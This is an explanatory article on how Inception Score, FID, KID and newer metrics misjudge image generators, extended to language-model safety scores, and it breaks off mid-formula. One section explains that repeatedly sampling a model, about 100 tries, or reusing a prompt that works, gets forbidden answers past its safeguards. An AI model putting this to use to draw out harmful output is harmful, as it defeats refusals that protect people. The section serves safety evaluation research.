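# What flawed image-generation metrics teach about measuring the full range of a model's behaviour

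## What a metric for a generative model measures

A generative model is a computer model that produces new samples resembling real ones, as image generators do with pictures and language models do with text. The model defines a probability distribution over its possible outputs, in which some are likely, others are rare, and most will never appear. According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), a model needs only a way to draw samples to be generative, even if no formula gives the probability of a particular sample.

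Researchers have ranked image generators by single numbers since 2016, first with the Inception Score (IS) and then, from 2017, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. They have since learned a lot about the flaws in these metrics. Developers of language models also publish single scores, notably for safety, and build them in a similar way. Whether those scores have the same flaws depends on their components.

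A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) warns that high probability means a passage is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

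Judging a generative model means comparing its distribution with the distribution of real data. Evaluators cannot inspect the real distribution directly, and often cannot inspect the model's either, so they must estimate how far apart the two are from a finite set of real pictures and as many generated pictures as they can produce. Inspecting pictures one at a time cannot reveal a lack of variety. A generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would pass, although it had lost nearly all the variety of its training data, a fault called mode collapse. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) uses a similarity score that compares one original picture with one generated picture. This score cannot measure diversity, so the paper uses FID for that.

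### Likelihood and the look of the samples

An obvious statistical way to compare a model with data is to take real pictures that the model did not train on, work out the probability it gives to each, and average the logarithms. This average log-likelihood falls when the model gives little probability to things that really occur. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model that gives zero probability to a region where real data lie is infinitely far from the data on this measure. The measure therefore heavily penalises missing variety. Language models learn by maximising this quantity on their training text.

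Likelihood, the probability a model assigns to given images, did not settle the ranking of image generators, partly because many of them cannot calculate it exactly. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of image generator in the late 2010s, turns random noise into a picture without computing a probability for the result. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, usually provide only a bound or an approximation.

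Where the number does exist, it can part ways with what people see. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed this with arguments that are old but mathematical, and so still hold. A lookup table that stores training pictures and hands them out at random produces convincing samples, yet it gives next to no probability to any new real picture, and its likelihood is very poor. The opposite case is stranger. Take a good model p and a source of white noise q, and build a mixture that uses p for 1% of its samples and q for the other 99%. Nearly everything that comes out is noise. For any picture x, however,

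log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log[0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100,

and log 100 is only about 4.61 nats (the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A loss of 4.61 would vanish in that comparison, and a model that produces noise 99% of the time could rank near the top.

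More recent work has looked at which pictures are most probable under a model. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models towards pictures of very high likelihood and mostly got cartoon-like drawings or blurry images, although the training data held no cartoons. On one set of face photographs, the likelihood estimate had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, and blurring a picture raised its likelihood. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same pattern among 12,000 generated pictures, where the most likely ones were simple, with clean backgrounds, and not necessarily of better quality. A biased coin shows how the most likely result can be unlike the typical ones. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it almost never happens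 because sequences with about 60 heads are far more numerous.

Likelihood is still a useful measure for some tasks. Theis and colleagues pointed out that the mixture of noise and a good model would still fill in missing pixels well, because the visible pixels of a real picture shift the mixture's weight to the good model. Likelihood also suits compression, which needs a model that gives some probability to every plausible picture. They advised choosing a measure that fits the use. People use an image generator for its samples, so researchers came to measure the samples.

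### The parts of a sample-based metric

*On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of samples that image metrics need at around 50,000, which is a lot to generate with a model that takes many steps to produce each picture.

Each picture then has to be turned into something a formula can compare, and raw pixels work badly for this. Theis and colleagues cut a window out of each of 50,000 small pictures, shifted the window by a few pixels and looked for the closest match among the unshifted ones. A shift of two pixels, which a person would hardly notice, could already make a different picture the closest match. Evaluators therefore pass every picture through a feature network, a fixed neural network already trained for another task, such as sorting photographs into classes, and compare the lists of numbers it produces. The choice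 of network determines which differences affect the score. Manduchi and colleagues warn that such a metric can miss significant features and give too much weight to arbitrary ones when the pictures are unlike the network's training data.

FID's summary formula reduces the two clouds of lists to one number, using only each cloud's mean (its average position) and covariances (how its numbers vary together). Two clouds that match on these get a perfect score, however much they differ otherwise. Other formulas give separate numbers for fidelity (how closely each sample resembles real ones) and coverage (how much of the real variety the model reproduces).

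The real pictures form the reference set, which defines what the generator should produce. A generator of excellent landscapes will score badly against a set of portraits. IS is an exception because it uses no reference set.

Finally, researchers have to check a metric against human judgement. They trust a metric because its scores agreed with people's judgements of the models available at the time. Walton (2025) notes in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that FID was checked when generated images were much worse. In the paper that introduced FID, models scored around 12.5 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, while the best score by 2025 was 3.15 (lower is better). The earlier check does not guarantee that FID still agrees with human judgement at these lower scores.

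Human ratings are also incomplete. Manduchi and colleagues observe that raters focus on individual samples and overlook how well the model reflects the data as a whole. Raters can therefore confirm that a metric tracks how images look, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it tracks variety, which was the reason for comparing distributions.

A metric should score real data highest, which can be checked without human raters. The Parzen window estimate, an early substitute for likelihood that is computed from samples, failed this test. On handwritten digits, Theis and colleagues obtained an estimate of 243 nats for real images and 313 for a crude model that only outputs cluster averages of the training images.

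### The same parts in a safety score

A language model's behavioural distribution describes how often the model produces each behaviour, across all the prompts it may receive and all the answers it may give to each. Chance affects both which prompt a user sends and which answer the model gives to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) treats prompts and answers as two axes of safety evaluation, and finds that existing work mostly explores the prompts and takes only one or a few answers to each.

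They also define the risk of a single prompt. Let c be a prompt, x an answer, and h(x; c) the verdict of a judge, either a person or another model, with 1 for harmful and 0 for anything else. The per-prompt risk is then

risk(c) = the probability that h(x; c) = 1 when the model answers c.

The average safety score is the share of test prompts on which the judge finds the model's answer acceptable. Papers often report its complement, the attack success rate. *ACTR* (2026), on safety across several languages, uses a typical version of this rate. It scores each test prompt 1 if the answer fulfils the prompt's malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses, then divides the sum by the number of prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the judge. If the test prompts were a representative sample of real use, the safety score would estimate one minus the average of risk(c).

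| Part | Image metric | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Generated pictures, often about 50,000 | Answers to test prompts, typically one to three per prompt |
| Conversion to numbers | Feature network, giving a long list of numbers | Judge, giving one label |
| Summary formula | For FID, a distance based on means and covariances | An average over prompts |
| Reference set | Real pictures | Usually none |
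| Human check | Agreement with people's view of the pictures | Agreement with people's labels |

The judge plays the role that the feature network played in image metrics, and much depends on it because it reduces a whole answer to a single label. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 100 answers to each of 90 safety prompts from each of two models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It then counted failures in the same answers in three ways. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS. When failures to refuse counted too, the ratio rose to 11.37. Counting gibberish as well lowered it to 2.49, because about 6% of the answers from GPT-OSS were gibberish.

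A safety test seldom includes a reference set of good behaviour, so the judge's instructions set the standard. This makes the human check more important, particularly when the judge is itself a language model. Manduchi and colleagues report that the scores of such judges correlate remarkably well with human judgement, but they also see a risk that these judges favour outputs that share their own characteristics and biases.

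### Two models with the same score

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both have an average safety score of 99%.

An evaluator who draws 1,000 prompts at random and takes one answer to each should expect about ten failures from either model. The count cannot tell the models apart, because each randomly drawn prompt has a 1% chance of failure with either one. Repeating the test on the same prompts shows the difference, because model B fails on the same ten or so prompts while model A fails on about ten others. With 100 answers to every prompt, model B still fails on about ten prompts, but model A fails at least once on about 634, since 1 − 0.99^100 is roughly 0.634.

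The difference affects both users and attackers. A user whose work falls within the 1% of prompts that model B fails on sees a failure every time, while other users see none. An attacker can get any forbidden answer out of model A by asking about 100 times. With model B, the attacker has to find a prompt that works, but can then reuse it every time.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the part that recurs whenever the model faces the same task, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If a failure counts as 1 and the target is 0, a prompt with risk r contributes r² of squared bias and r(1 − r) of variance. Model A's error of 0.01 therefore consists of 0.0001 squared bias and 0.0099 variance, while Model B's error, also 0.01, is all squared bias.

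Combining several answers reduces only variance. Hägele and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by averaging its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If model A only has to decide whether to refuse, and its attempts are independent, a majority vote over three attempts would cut its failure rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The same vote would not help model B. Its developers need to find the bad prompts, work out what they have in common, and retrain the model or block such requests. Blocking would not help with model A, where no prompt is worse than another. Voting is also of limited use for a model that acts in the world, since, as Hägele and colleagues note, such a model usually cannot undo an action and try again.

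Real models seem to lie somewhere between A and B. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, the share with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. The single try used the most likely token at every step, while the repeated tries drew tokens at random, so the change in sampling method may explain some of the increase. The risk is also uneven across requests. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%, so 10,000 tries produced no harmful answer to about four in five requests.

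## How Inception Score and FID turn a distribution into one number

Models A and B had the same average safety score because an average does not depend on which prompts the failures fall on. IS and FID use more complicated formulas, but very different sets of pictures can still produce the same value.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first asked paid online workers to tell generated pictures from real ones. The results depended on the task setup and the workers' motivation. Workers who received feedback on their mistakes also became better at spotting flaws, which made the same generators look worse. The researchers proposed the Inception Score (IS) as an automatic alternative and found that it agreed well with the workers' judgements.

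IS relies on Inception, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. For a picture x, Inception gives each class y a probability, written p(y|x). Averaging these probabilities over all the generated pictures gives p(y), the overall mix of classes. The score is

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ).

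KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the sum, over all classes, of p(y|x) times the logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y). It is zero when the two sets are identical, and large when Inception is confident about a picture's class and that class makes up only a small part of the overall mix. Salimans and colleagues took confidence as a sign that the picture shows a recognisable object, and an even mix of classes as a sign of variety. The exponential only makes the scores easier to compare.

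Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrote the formula as

ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the picture, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 1,000 classes, H(y) cannot exceed ln 1,000, and H(y|x) cannot fall below zero, so IS always lies between 1 and 1,000. A generator that repeats a single picture gets the lowest score, because p(y|x) and p(y) are then the same.

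IS therefore detects a lack of variety between classes, but it does not detect a lack of variety within a class. Imagine a generator that has memorised one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes and produces them equally often. Suppose also that Inception is certain about each photograph. Then p(y|x) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, while p(y) is 1/1,000 for every class. The divergence for each picture is

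1 × ln(1 ÷ 1/1,000) = ln 1,000,

and the exponential of that is 1,000, the maximum. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) makes the same point. This generator would reproduce less than 0.1% of ImageNet and create nothing new.

Real photographs score far lower. Barratt and Sharma obtained about 64 and 66 for held-out ImageNet photographs, using two versions of the Inception-v3 network. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues found that real pictures from a bedroom dataset scored 2.36, below all eight GANs they tested, which scored between 2.40 and 3.46. They concluded that IS means little for bedrooms, which are very unlike the variety of objects in ImageNet's classes. IS thus fails the check that a metric should score real data highest.

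Barratt and Sharma also showed how to reach a near-perfect score without realistic pictures. They started from random pixels, chose a class, and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise Inception's confidence in that class. Doing this for all 1,000 classes gave a score of 986, when the best published scores were around 10. When they started from a GAN's pictures instead, the score was 900, although the pictures looked no more natural than before.

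This critique is now of historical interest, since FID replaced IS as the main metric. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) still describes FID as the standard measure for image generation.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the lack of a reference set as a drawback of IS and introduces FID to correct it.

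To compute FID, an evaluator resizes every real and generated picture to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through Inception. Instead of the class probabilities, the evaluator takes 2,048 numbers from a layer near the end of the network. These are the picture's features. The evaluator then works out the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features, separately for the real and the generated pictures. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix for the real pictures, and m and S those for the generated ones. Then

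FID = ‖μ − m‖² + Tr( Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½ ).

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the spread of the two sets and the way their features vary together. Tr stands for trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, whose standard deviation is σ for real pictures and s for generated ones, the formula becomes

(μ − m)² + (σ − s)².

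FID does penalise lost variety. If a generator always produces the same picture, s is zero, so the distance is at least σ² even if the mean is exactly right. Heusel and colleagues tested FID on pictures of celebrity faces. It rose steadily as they added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, and as they mixed in more unrelated ImageNet pictures.

With 2,048 features, the mean and covariances come to about 2.1 million different numbers. They would describe the data completely if the features followed a Gaussian distribution, the multi-dimensional bell curve, because a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariances. Inception's features are not Gaussian. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero.

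### Different distributions at distance zero

A small example shows what FID leaves out. Suppose there is one feature, and that half of the real data lie at −1 and half at +1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The generator draws its values from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Fréchet distance is

(0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0,

which is a perfect score. Yet the generator's most likely values are around 0, where there are no real data at all. About 38% of its output lies within 0.5 of zero, and only about 10% lies within 0.1 of either real value.

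Bińkowski and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same Inception features but does not treat them as Gaussian. It relies on a kernel, a formula that gives a similarity score to any two pictures. For feature lists x and y of length d, the kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where x·y multiplies matching features and adds up the results. KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated pictures, plus the average similarity between pairs of real pictures, minus twice the average similarity between a generated picture and a real one. If the two distributions are the same, these terms cancel.

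With one feature, the kernel expands to 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³. Taking the averages and collecting terms gives

KID = 3(difference in the mean of x)² + 3(difference in the mean of x²)² + (difference in the mean of x³)².

KID can therefore detect some differences that FID misses, notably lopsidedness. For instance, a generator that produces 2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8 also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its Fréchet distance from the data at −1 and +1 is zero. But its mean of x³ is 1.5 instead of 0, so KID is 2.25.

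KID is also zero for the bell curve, because the bell curve and the real data have the same means of x, x² and x³ (0, 1 and 0). They first differ in the mean of x⁴, which is 3 for the bell curve and 1 for the real data. Replacing the cube in the kernel with a fourth power would raise the distance to 4, but other pairs of distributions would match on the first four averages and still differ. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID on microscope images, warns that a low score does not necessarily mean that the predictions cover the full range of the experimental data.

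Some other kernels avoid this problem. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off with distance, the same calculation gives zero only for identical distributions. But evaluators have to choose how quickly similarity falls off, and Bińkowski and colleagues picked the cubic kernel partly because it has no such setting to tune.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) states that for any distribution whose variances are finite and not all zero, a different distribution exists with the same mean and covariances. The distance between the two is therefore zero under any metric that depends only on those quantities, such as FID.

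The proof has two cases. If the original distribution is not Gaussian, the second distribution can be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariances. If the original is Gaussian, the second can be built by rotating the axes so that the features are uncorrelated, then randomly setting each feature to one standard deviation above or below its mean. With one feature, this gives two equally likely points, as in the example above. Chen notes that earlier papers had already found such pairs and tested how badly FID could go wrong on real image data.

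In the main experiment, Chen started with 512 pictures of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. An optimisation program then adjusted the pixels until the Inception mean and covariances came close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7. A set of 512 held-out real photographs scored a much worse 58.6 against the same reference. KID was close to zero for both sets.

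A second experiment used features directly instead of images. Chen built 2,500 feature lists that formed two separate clusters, then adjusted them to match exactly the mean and covariances of a reference set of real features. The constructed lists had an FID of 0.003, compared with 19.5 for held-out real features.

| Constructed set | Size of each set | FID of held-out real data | FID of constructed set |
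|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pictures fitted to ImageNet | 512 | 58.6 | 24.7 |
| Noise pictures fitted to CIFAR-10 | 512 | 76.0 | 31.1 |
| Two-cluster features fitted to CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 19.5 | 0.003 |
| Two-cluster features fitted to Tiny-ImageNet | 2,500 | 25.9 | 0.002 |

The constructed sets had an unfair advantage in these comparisons because Chen fitted them to the same data used to score them. Held-out real data differ from the reference by chance, and these differences are large in sets this small. In a further test, Chen removed the advantage by drawing the two-cluster features at random from a distribution whose mean and covariances matched those of the real features in general. With 2,000 feature lists per set, the FID was 24.5 for the two-cluster features and 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. The constructed features no longer scored better than real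 ones, but the scores were too close to tell the two apart, even with the larger sample.

These experiments show what can score well on FID, but an ordinary generator may never produce such outputs. Even training directly on the Fréchet distance need not produce noise. When Yang and colleagues trained existing generators this way, the images improved.

### Too narrow or too varied

FID also doesn't show which way a generator is wrong. In the one-feature formula, if the real images have a standard deviation of 1, generators with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.1 both have 0.01 added to their scores. The first generator has too little variety and the second too much, so their developers would need to make opposite changes. KID has the same limitation.

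Chen showed this by shrinking and stretching a set of real features around their mean. FID was nearly the same for features shrunk to 80% of their normal spread as for features stretched to 110%. Its lowest value, 19.43, came at 90%, compared with 19.50 for the unaltered features. With unlimited data, FID would be lowest at 100%, so the slightly lower score at 90% comes from the limited sample.

Chen's proposed replacement is called ZID, short for Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic. It works as follows:

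1. Pool the real and generated features and measure the similarity of every pair. ZID does this in three ways. One is based on the ranking of each item's nearest neighbours, and two use Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow.
2. For each kind of similarity, add up the values for all pairs of real items, and do the same for all pairs of generated items.
3. Combine the two totals into a weighted sum and a difference. A high sum suggests that the two sets lie in different places, because items resemble their own set more than the other. A difference far from its expected value suggests that one set is more tightly packed.
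4. Compare each result with what would be expected if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random. This gives six standardised numbers.
5. Combine the six into a single score, which depends mostly on the most extreme of them.

To test whether the two sets differ at all, Chen shuffles the labels, typically 499 times, and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a score at least as high as the original labels do. ZID also gives a signed number for spread, negative if the generated set is too narrow and positive if too varied. ZID gives no direction when the evidence is weak or the three kinds of similarity conflict.

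The noise pictures received a ZID score of 17.2, against 0.86 for held-out photographs, and none of the 499 shuffles reached 17.2.

Chen also tried ZID on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, at different guidance settings. Higher guidance makes pictures match the requested class more closely but reduces their variety. The test used six ImageNet classes, with 500 pictures per class at each setting. The results for one class show why the sign is useful. Recall, in the third column, measures coverage.

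| Guidance | FID | Recall | ZID's signed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.73 | +44.7 (too varied) |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.54 | −5.9 (too narrow) |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.34 | −71.5 (too narrow) |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.11 | −128.3 (too narrow) |

The lowest and highest guidance settings have equally bad FID scores, but for different reasons. Many pictures don't resemble real ones at the lowest setting, while the model has lost most of its variety at the highest. The ZID sign was positive for all six classes at a guidance of 1 and negative at 2, 4 and 8. A second model, SiT-XL/2, followed nearly the same pattern, except that ZID gave no direction for one class at a guidance of 2.

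ZID was the most consistent method in tests with controlled changes to real features. Chen made eight kinds of change, such as shifting the features, shrinking them or splitting them into clusters, and ZID detected each kind at least 70% of the time. Each of the 12 established methods in the comparison had at least one kind of change that it detected no more than 8% of the time. FID correctly identified which of two sets had lost more variety in only 27 of 100 cases, while ZID did so in all 100.

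However, FID was better than ZID at detecting missing classes, a kind of lost variety that matters in practice. When Chen removed two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, FID detected the loss 93% of the time and ZID 85%. FID also correctly ranked a face generator at several levels of deliberately reduced variety. ZID sometimes gave no direction, as with the noise pictures and with one diffusion model at two of three settings. ZID scores are comparable only when the sample size, feature network and reference set are the same. The method dates from August 2026, and the evidence for it comes from its inventor.

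### Why small samples inflate FID

In Chen's tests, two sets of real features from the same source had an FID above zero, when it should have been zero. The error shrank as the sets grew.

This happens because FID counts chance differences as real ones. Suppose two samples of n values come from the same distribution, with standard deviation σ. Their means will differ slightly, and the squared difference will average 2σ²/n. FID adds up these squared differences over 2,048 features, and they cannot cancel out because squares are never negative. It also includes errors in the covariances. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable estimate of the covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 pictures.

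Comparing all generators at the same sample size does not fully solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the excess is roughly K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K varies between generators. They trained two GANs with the same design, and which one had the better FID depended on the sample size. Bińkowski and colleagues built an example where even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong ranking.

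Repeating the measurement will not reveal the error, because every measurement is too high by about the same amount. Chong and Forsyth measured the FID of StyleGAN, a face generator, 50 times with 50,000 pictures each time. The average was 4.33 and the standard deviation was only 0.04.

Chong and Forsyth's solution is to estimate what FID would be with unlimited pictures. The evaluator generates 50,000 pictures, computes FID for 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000, and plots the results against 1/N, where N is the sample size. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending it to 1/N = 0 gives the estimate. Chong and Forsyth could not check this value directly, but the same method accurately predicted FID at 100,000 pictures from only 50,000.

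Chen's figures for real data against real data make it possible to try this by hand. A line through 24.3 at N = 2,000 and 1.99 at N = 25,000 has a slope of

(24.3 − 1.99) ÷ (1/2,000 − 1/25,000) ≈ 48,500,

and it meets 1/N = 0 at about 0.05, very near the correct answer of zero. The line also predicts 19.45 for N = 2,500, where Chen measured 19.5. In this case both sets grew together. Chong and Forsyth keep the reference set fixed, so their method removes only the error that comes from having too few generated pictures.

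Small samples bias IS in the opposite direction, making it too low. IS estimates the mix of classes from the same pictures it scores, and a small sample tends to look less varied than the generator's full output. The original recipe split 50,000 pictures into ten batches and scored each separately. Each batch averaged five pictures per ImageNet class, which Barratt and Sharma considered too few.

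KID has no such bias. Its estimates average out to the true value at any sample size, although a single estimate can be slightly below zero. But it can still be insensitive to a loss of spread. In one of Chen's tests, with 100 samples of 100 features each, KID detected losses of between 5% and 25% in less than a quarter of cases.

### Resizing and compression

FID can also change when the generator stays the same. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) traced large differences in FID to the software that prepares the images for Inception.

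To shrink an image correctly, a program must blur it first, and blur it more for larger reductions. Otherwise, fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns, called aliasing. The standard FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries, applied the same small amount of blur regardless of the reduction. Parmar and colleagues shrank one set of real face photographs with a correct method and with each of these programs, then computed the FID between the correct version and each of the others. It should have been close to zero, but it was 4.3 for TensorFlow, 4.4 for PyTorch, and 7.4 for a method with no blurring.

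These numbers are large for this dataset. StyleGAN2, a leading face generator at the time, had an FID of 2.98 when the researchers resized both sets correctly. Its FID rose to 7.45 when they resized the real pictures correctly but used either of the two programs for the generated ones. The FIDs of recent methods usually differed by less than 1 point. A mismatch in resizing can easily occur because researchers often download ready-made statistics for the real pictures and process only the generated ones themselves.

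Resizing the real and generated pictures with the same poor method hides the problem. StyleGAN2's score then improved to 2.75 with the PyTorch and TensorFlow programs, and to 2.68 with the crude method. Parmar and colleagues concluded that correct resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between the two sets.

File format also affects FID. JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Parmar and colleagues compared real, uncompressed face photographs, 256 pixels wide, with the same photographs saved as JPEGs at a common quality setting of 75. The two versions looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21, far worse than StyleGAN2's score of around 3.

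Compression can also improve a score. One dataset of church photographs consists of JPEG files, and a generator trained on it learned to reproduce churches better than the faint traces of compression. Its FID was 4.00 when researchers saved its pictures without loss, and 3.48 when they saved the same pictures as JPEGs at quality 87. Readers of a published comparison could mistake this gain for an improvement in the generator.

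KID showed similar effects in these tests, and Parmar and colleagues expect the same of any metric that uses pictures prepared this way. They released a program called clean-fid to standardise the steps, and advised researchers to store new datasets without lossy compression. When they scored versions of one model saved during training, the version with the best score could differ depending on whether the pictures were resized correctly, so the resizing method can change which version a developer keeps.

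## The feature network decides which differences count

If the feature network gives two pictures the same list of numbers, neither FID nor KID can tell them apart.

Inception-v3 became the standard network largely because FID reused it from IS, which was introduced a year earlier. IS requires a classifier, and Inception-v3's developers had trained it to classify photographs, not to judge how similar two pictures are.

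### What Inception responds to

A classifier can ignore anything that does not help it choose the right class. Inception computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features that FID uses, plus a constant, so these features are closely tied to the classes. Faces fit these classes badly because ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Cluttered scenes also fit badly because a typical ImageNet photograph has only one prominent object.

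In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues measured how different parts of a picture affect FID. They computed the statistics for 49,999 generated pictures, added one more, and calculated how strongly each area of the new picture affected the score. With faces, the most influential areas were usually outside the face. These areas matched where Inception had detected its most likely class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. With cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the influential areas were mostly on the animal.

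The final version of this work dates from 2023. The generators it tested are long out of date, but its main finding is about Inception, which FID still uses.

### Selecting pictures to match the classes

If FID depends so much on ImageNet classes, a set of generated faces should score better when Inception labels as many of them "seat belt" or "bow tie" as it does in a set of real faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator, StyleGAN2. They counted how many of 50,000 real faces had each class as Inception's most likely label, then drew generated faces until the counts matched, discarding any extras. FID improved from 5.30 to 4.70.

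In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 candidate faces and adjusted a weight for each to make FID as low as possible. Drawing 50,000 faces according to these weights brought FID down to 1.78. The improvement was not obvious in the pictures, though one of this size should be. Faces with high weights had visible flaws about as often as faces with low weights.

Other feature networks did not confirm the improvement either. The table shows how much the Fréchet distance fell when the researchers measured the same selected faces with different networks. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions, and SwAV learned from pictures without class labels.

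| Feature network | After matching the top class | After the full selection |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The pictures may have improved slightly, but most of the gain appeared only in networks trained to recognise ImageNet classes. Changing the formula did not help, as KID fell by 87.5% on the selected faces and a version of KID with a Gaussian kernel fell by 88.1%. All three formulas rely on Inception features, which the selection had made more alike.

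A generator can gain this advantage without anyone intending it. A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. Projected FastGAN uses a discriminator built on a network already trained on ImageNet. On faces, Projected FastGAN reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although its faces had more distortions and people in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the Fréchet distance with CLIP features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the discriminator passed on information about ImageNet classes, so that the generator learned to reproduce the details that improve FID.

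They still considered FID reliable for spotting failed training runs and for tuning the settings of a single design, based partly on reports from people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. Their warning was about comparing very different designs or training methods.

### CLIP features and a kernel distance

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the network and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP features and combines similarities in the same way as KID, but with the Gaussian kernel

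k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ),

where σ is fixed at 10. They multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions, compared with about a million labelled photographs for Inception, so they expected it to cope better with the varied scenes that people request from text-to-image models.

Simple noise and blur do raise FID, so Jayasumana and colleagues used a subtler distortion. They took pictures from Muse, Google's text-to-image model, and converted each into a grid of codes that a decoder can turn back into a picture. They replaced each code with a random one 20% of the time, then decoded the result. The pictures were visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly worsened, from 0.721 to 1.190. Even when they distorted real photographs in the same way and compared them with the clean originals, FID improved over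 the first few levels of distortion.

FID also failed to track improvement during generation. Muse refines its pictures step by step, and people can easily see them get better. CMMD scores improved with each step, while FID scores got worse. The researchers then asked raters to compare pictures from the full Muse model with pictures from a version that stopped early, using 1,633 prompts. Raters preferred the full model's picture in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened version's in 6.9%. CMMD also rated the full model higher, but FID and KID rated the shortened version higher.

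CMMD changes both the feature network and the distance that FID uses, so these results alone do not show which change helped. KID uses a kernel distance but keeps FID's Inception features, and its failure suggests that changing the distance alone is not enough. The raters compared pictures in pairs, so their agreement with CMMD does not show whether the metric can measure how much of the range of real images a model covers.

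### Splitting the Fréchet distance into directions

A single distance does not show which differences produced it. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) introduced a way to identify them that works with any feature network.

Picture the real features as a cloud of points with a Gaussian shape, and the generated features as another. The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that the points of the real cloud have to travel to form the generated one. Let T(x) be the place where the best plan sends the point x, and let w be a direction in feature space, written as a list of numbers with length 1. The directional Fréchet distance is

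FD(w) = average over x of [ w · (x − T(x)) ]².

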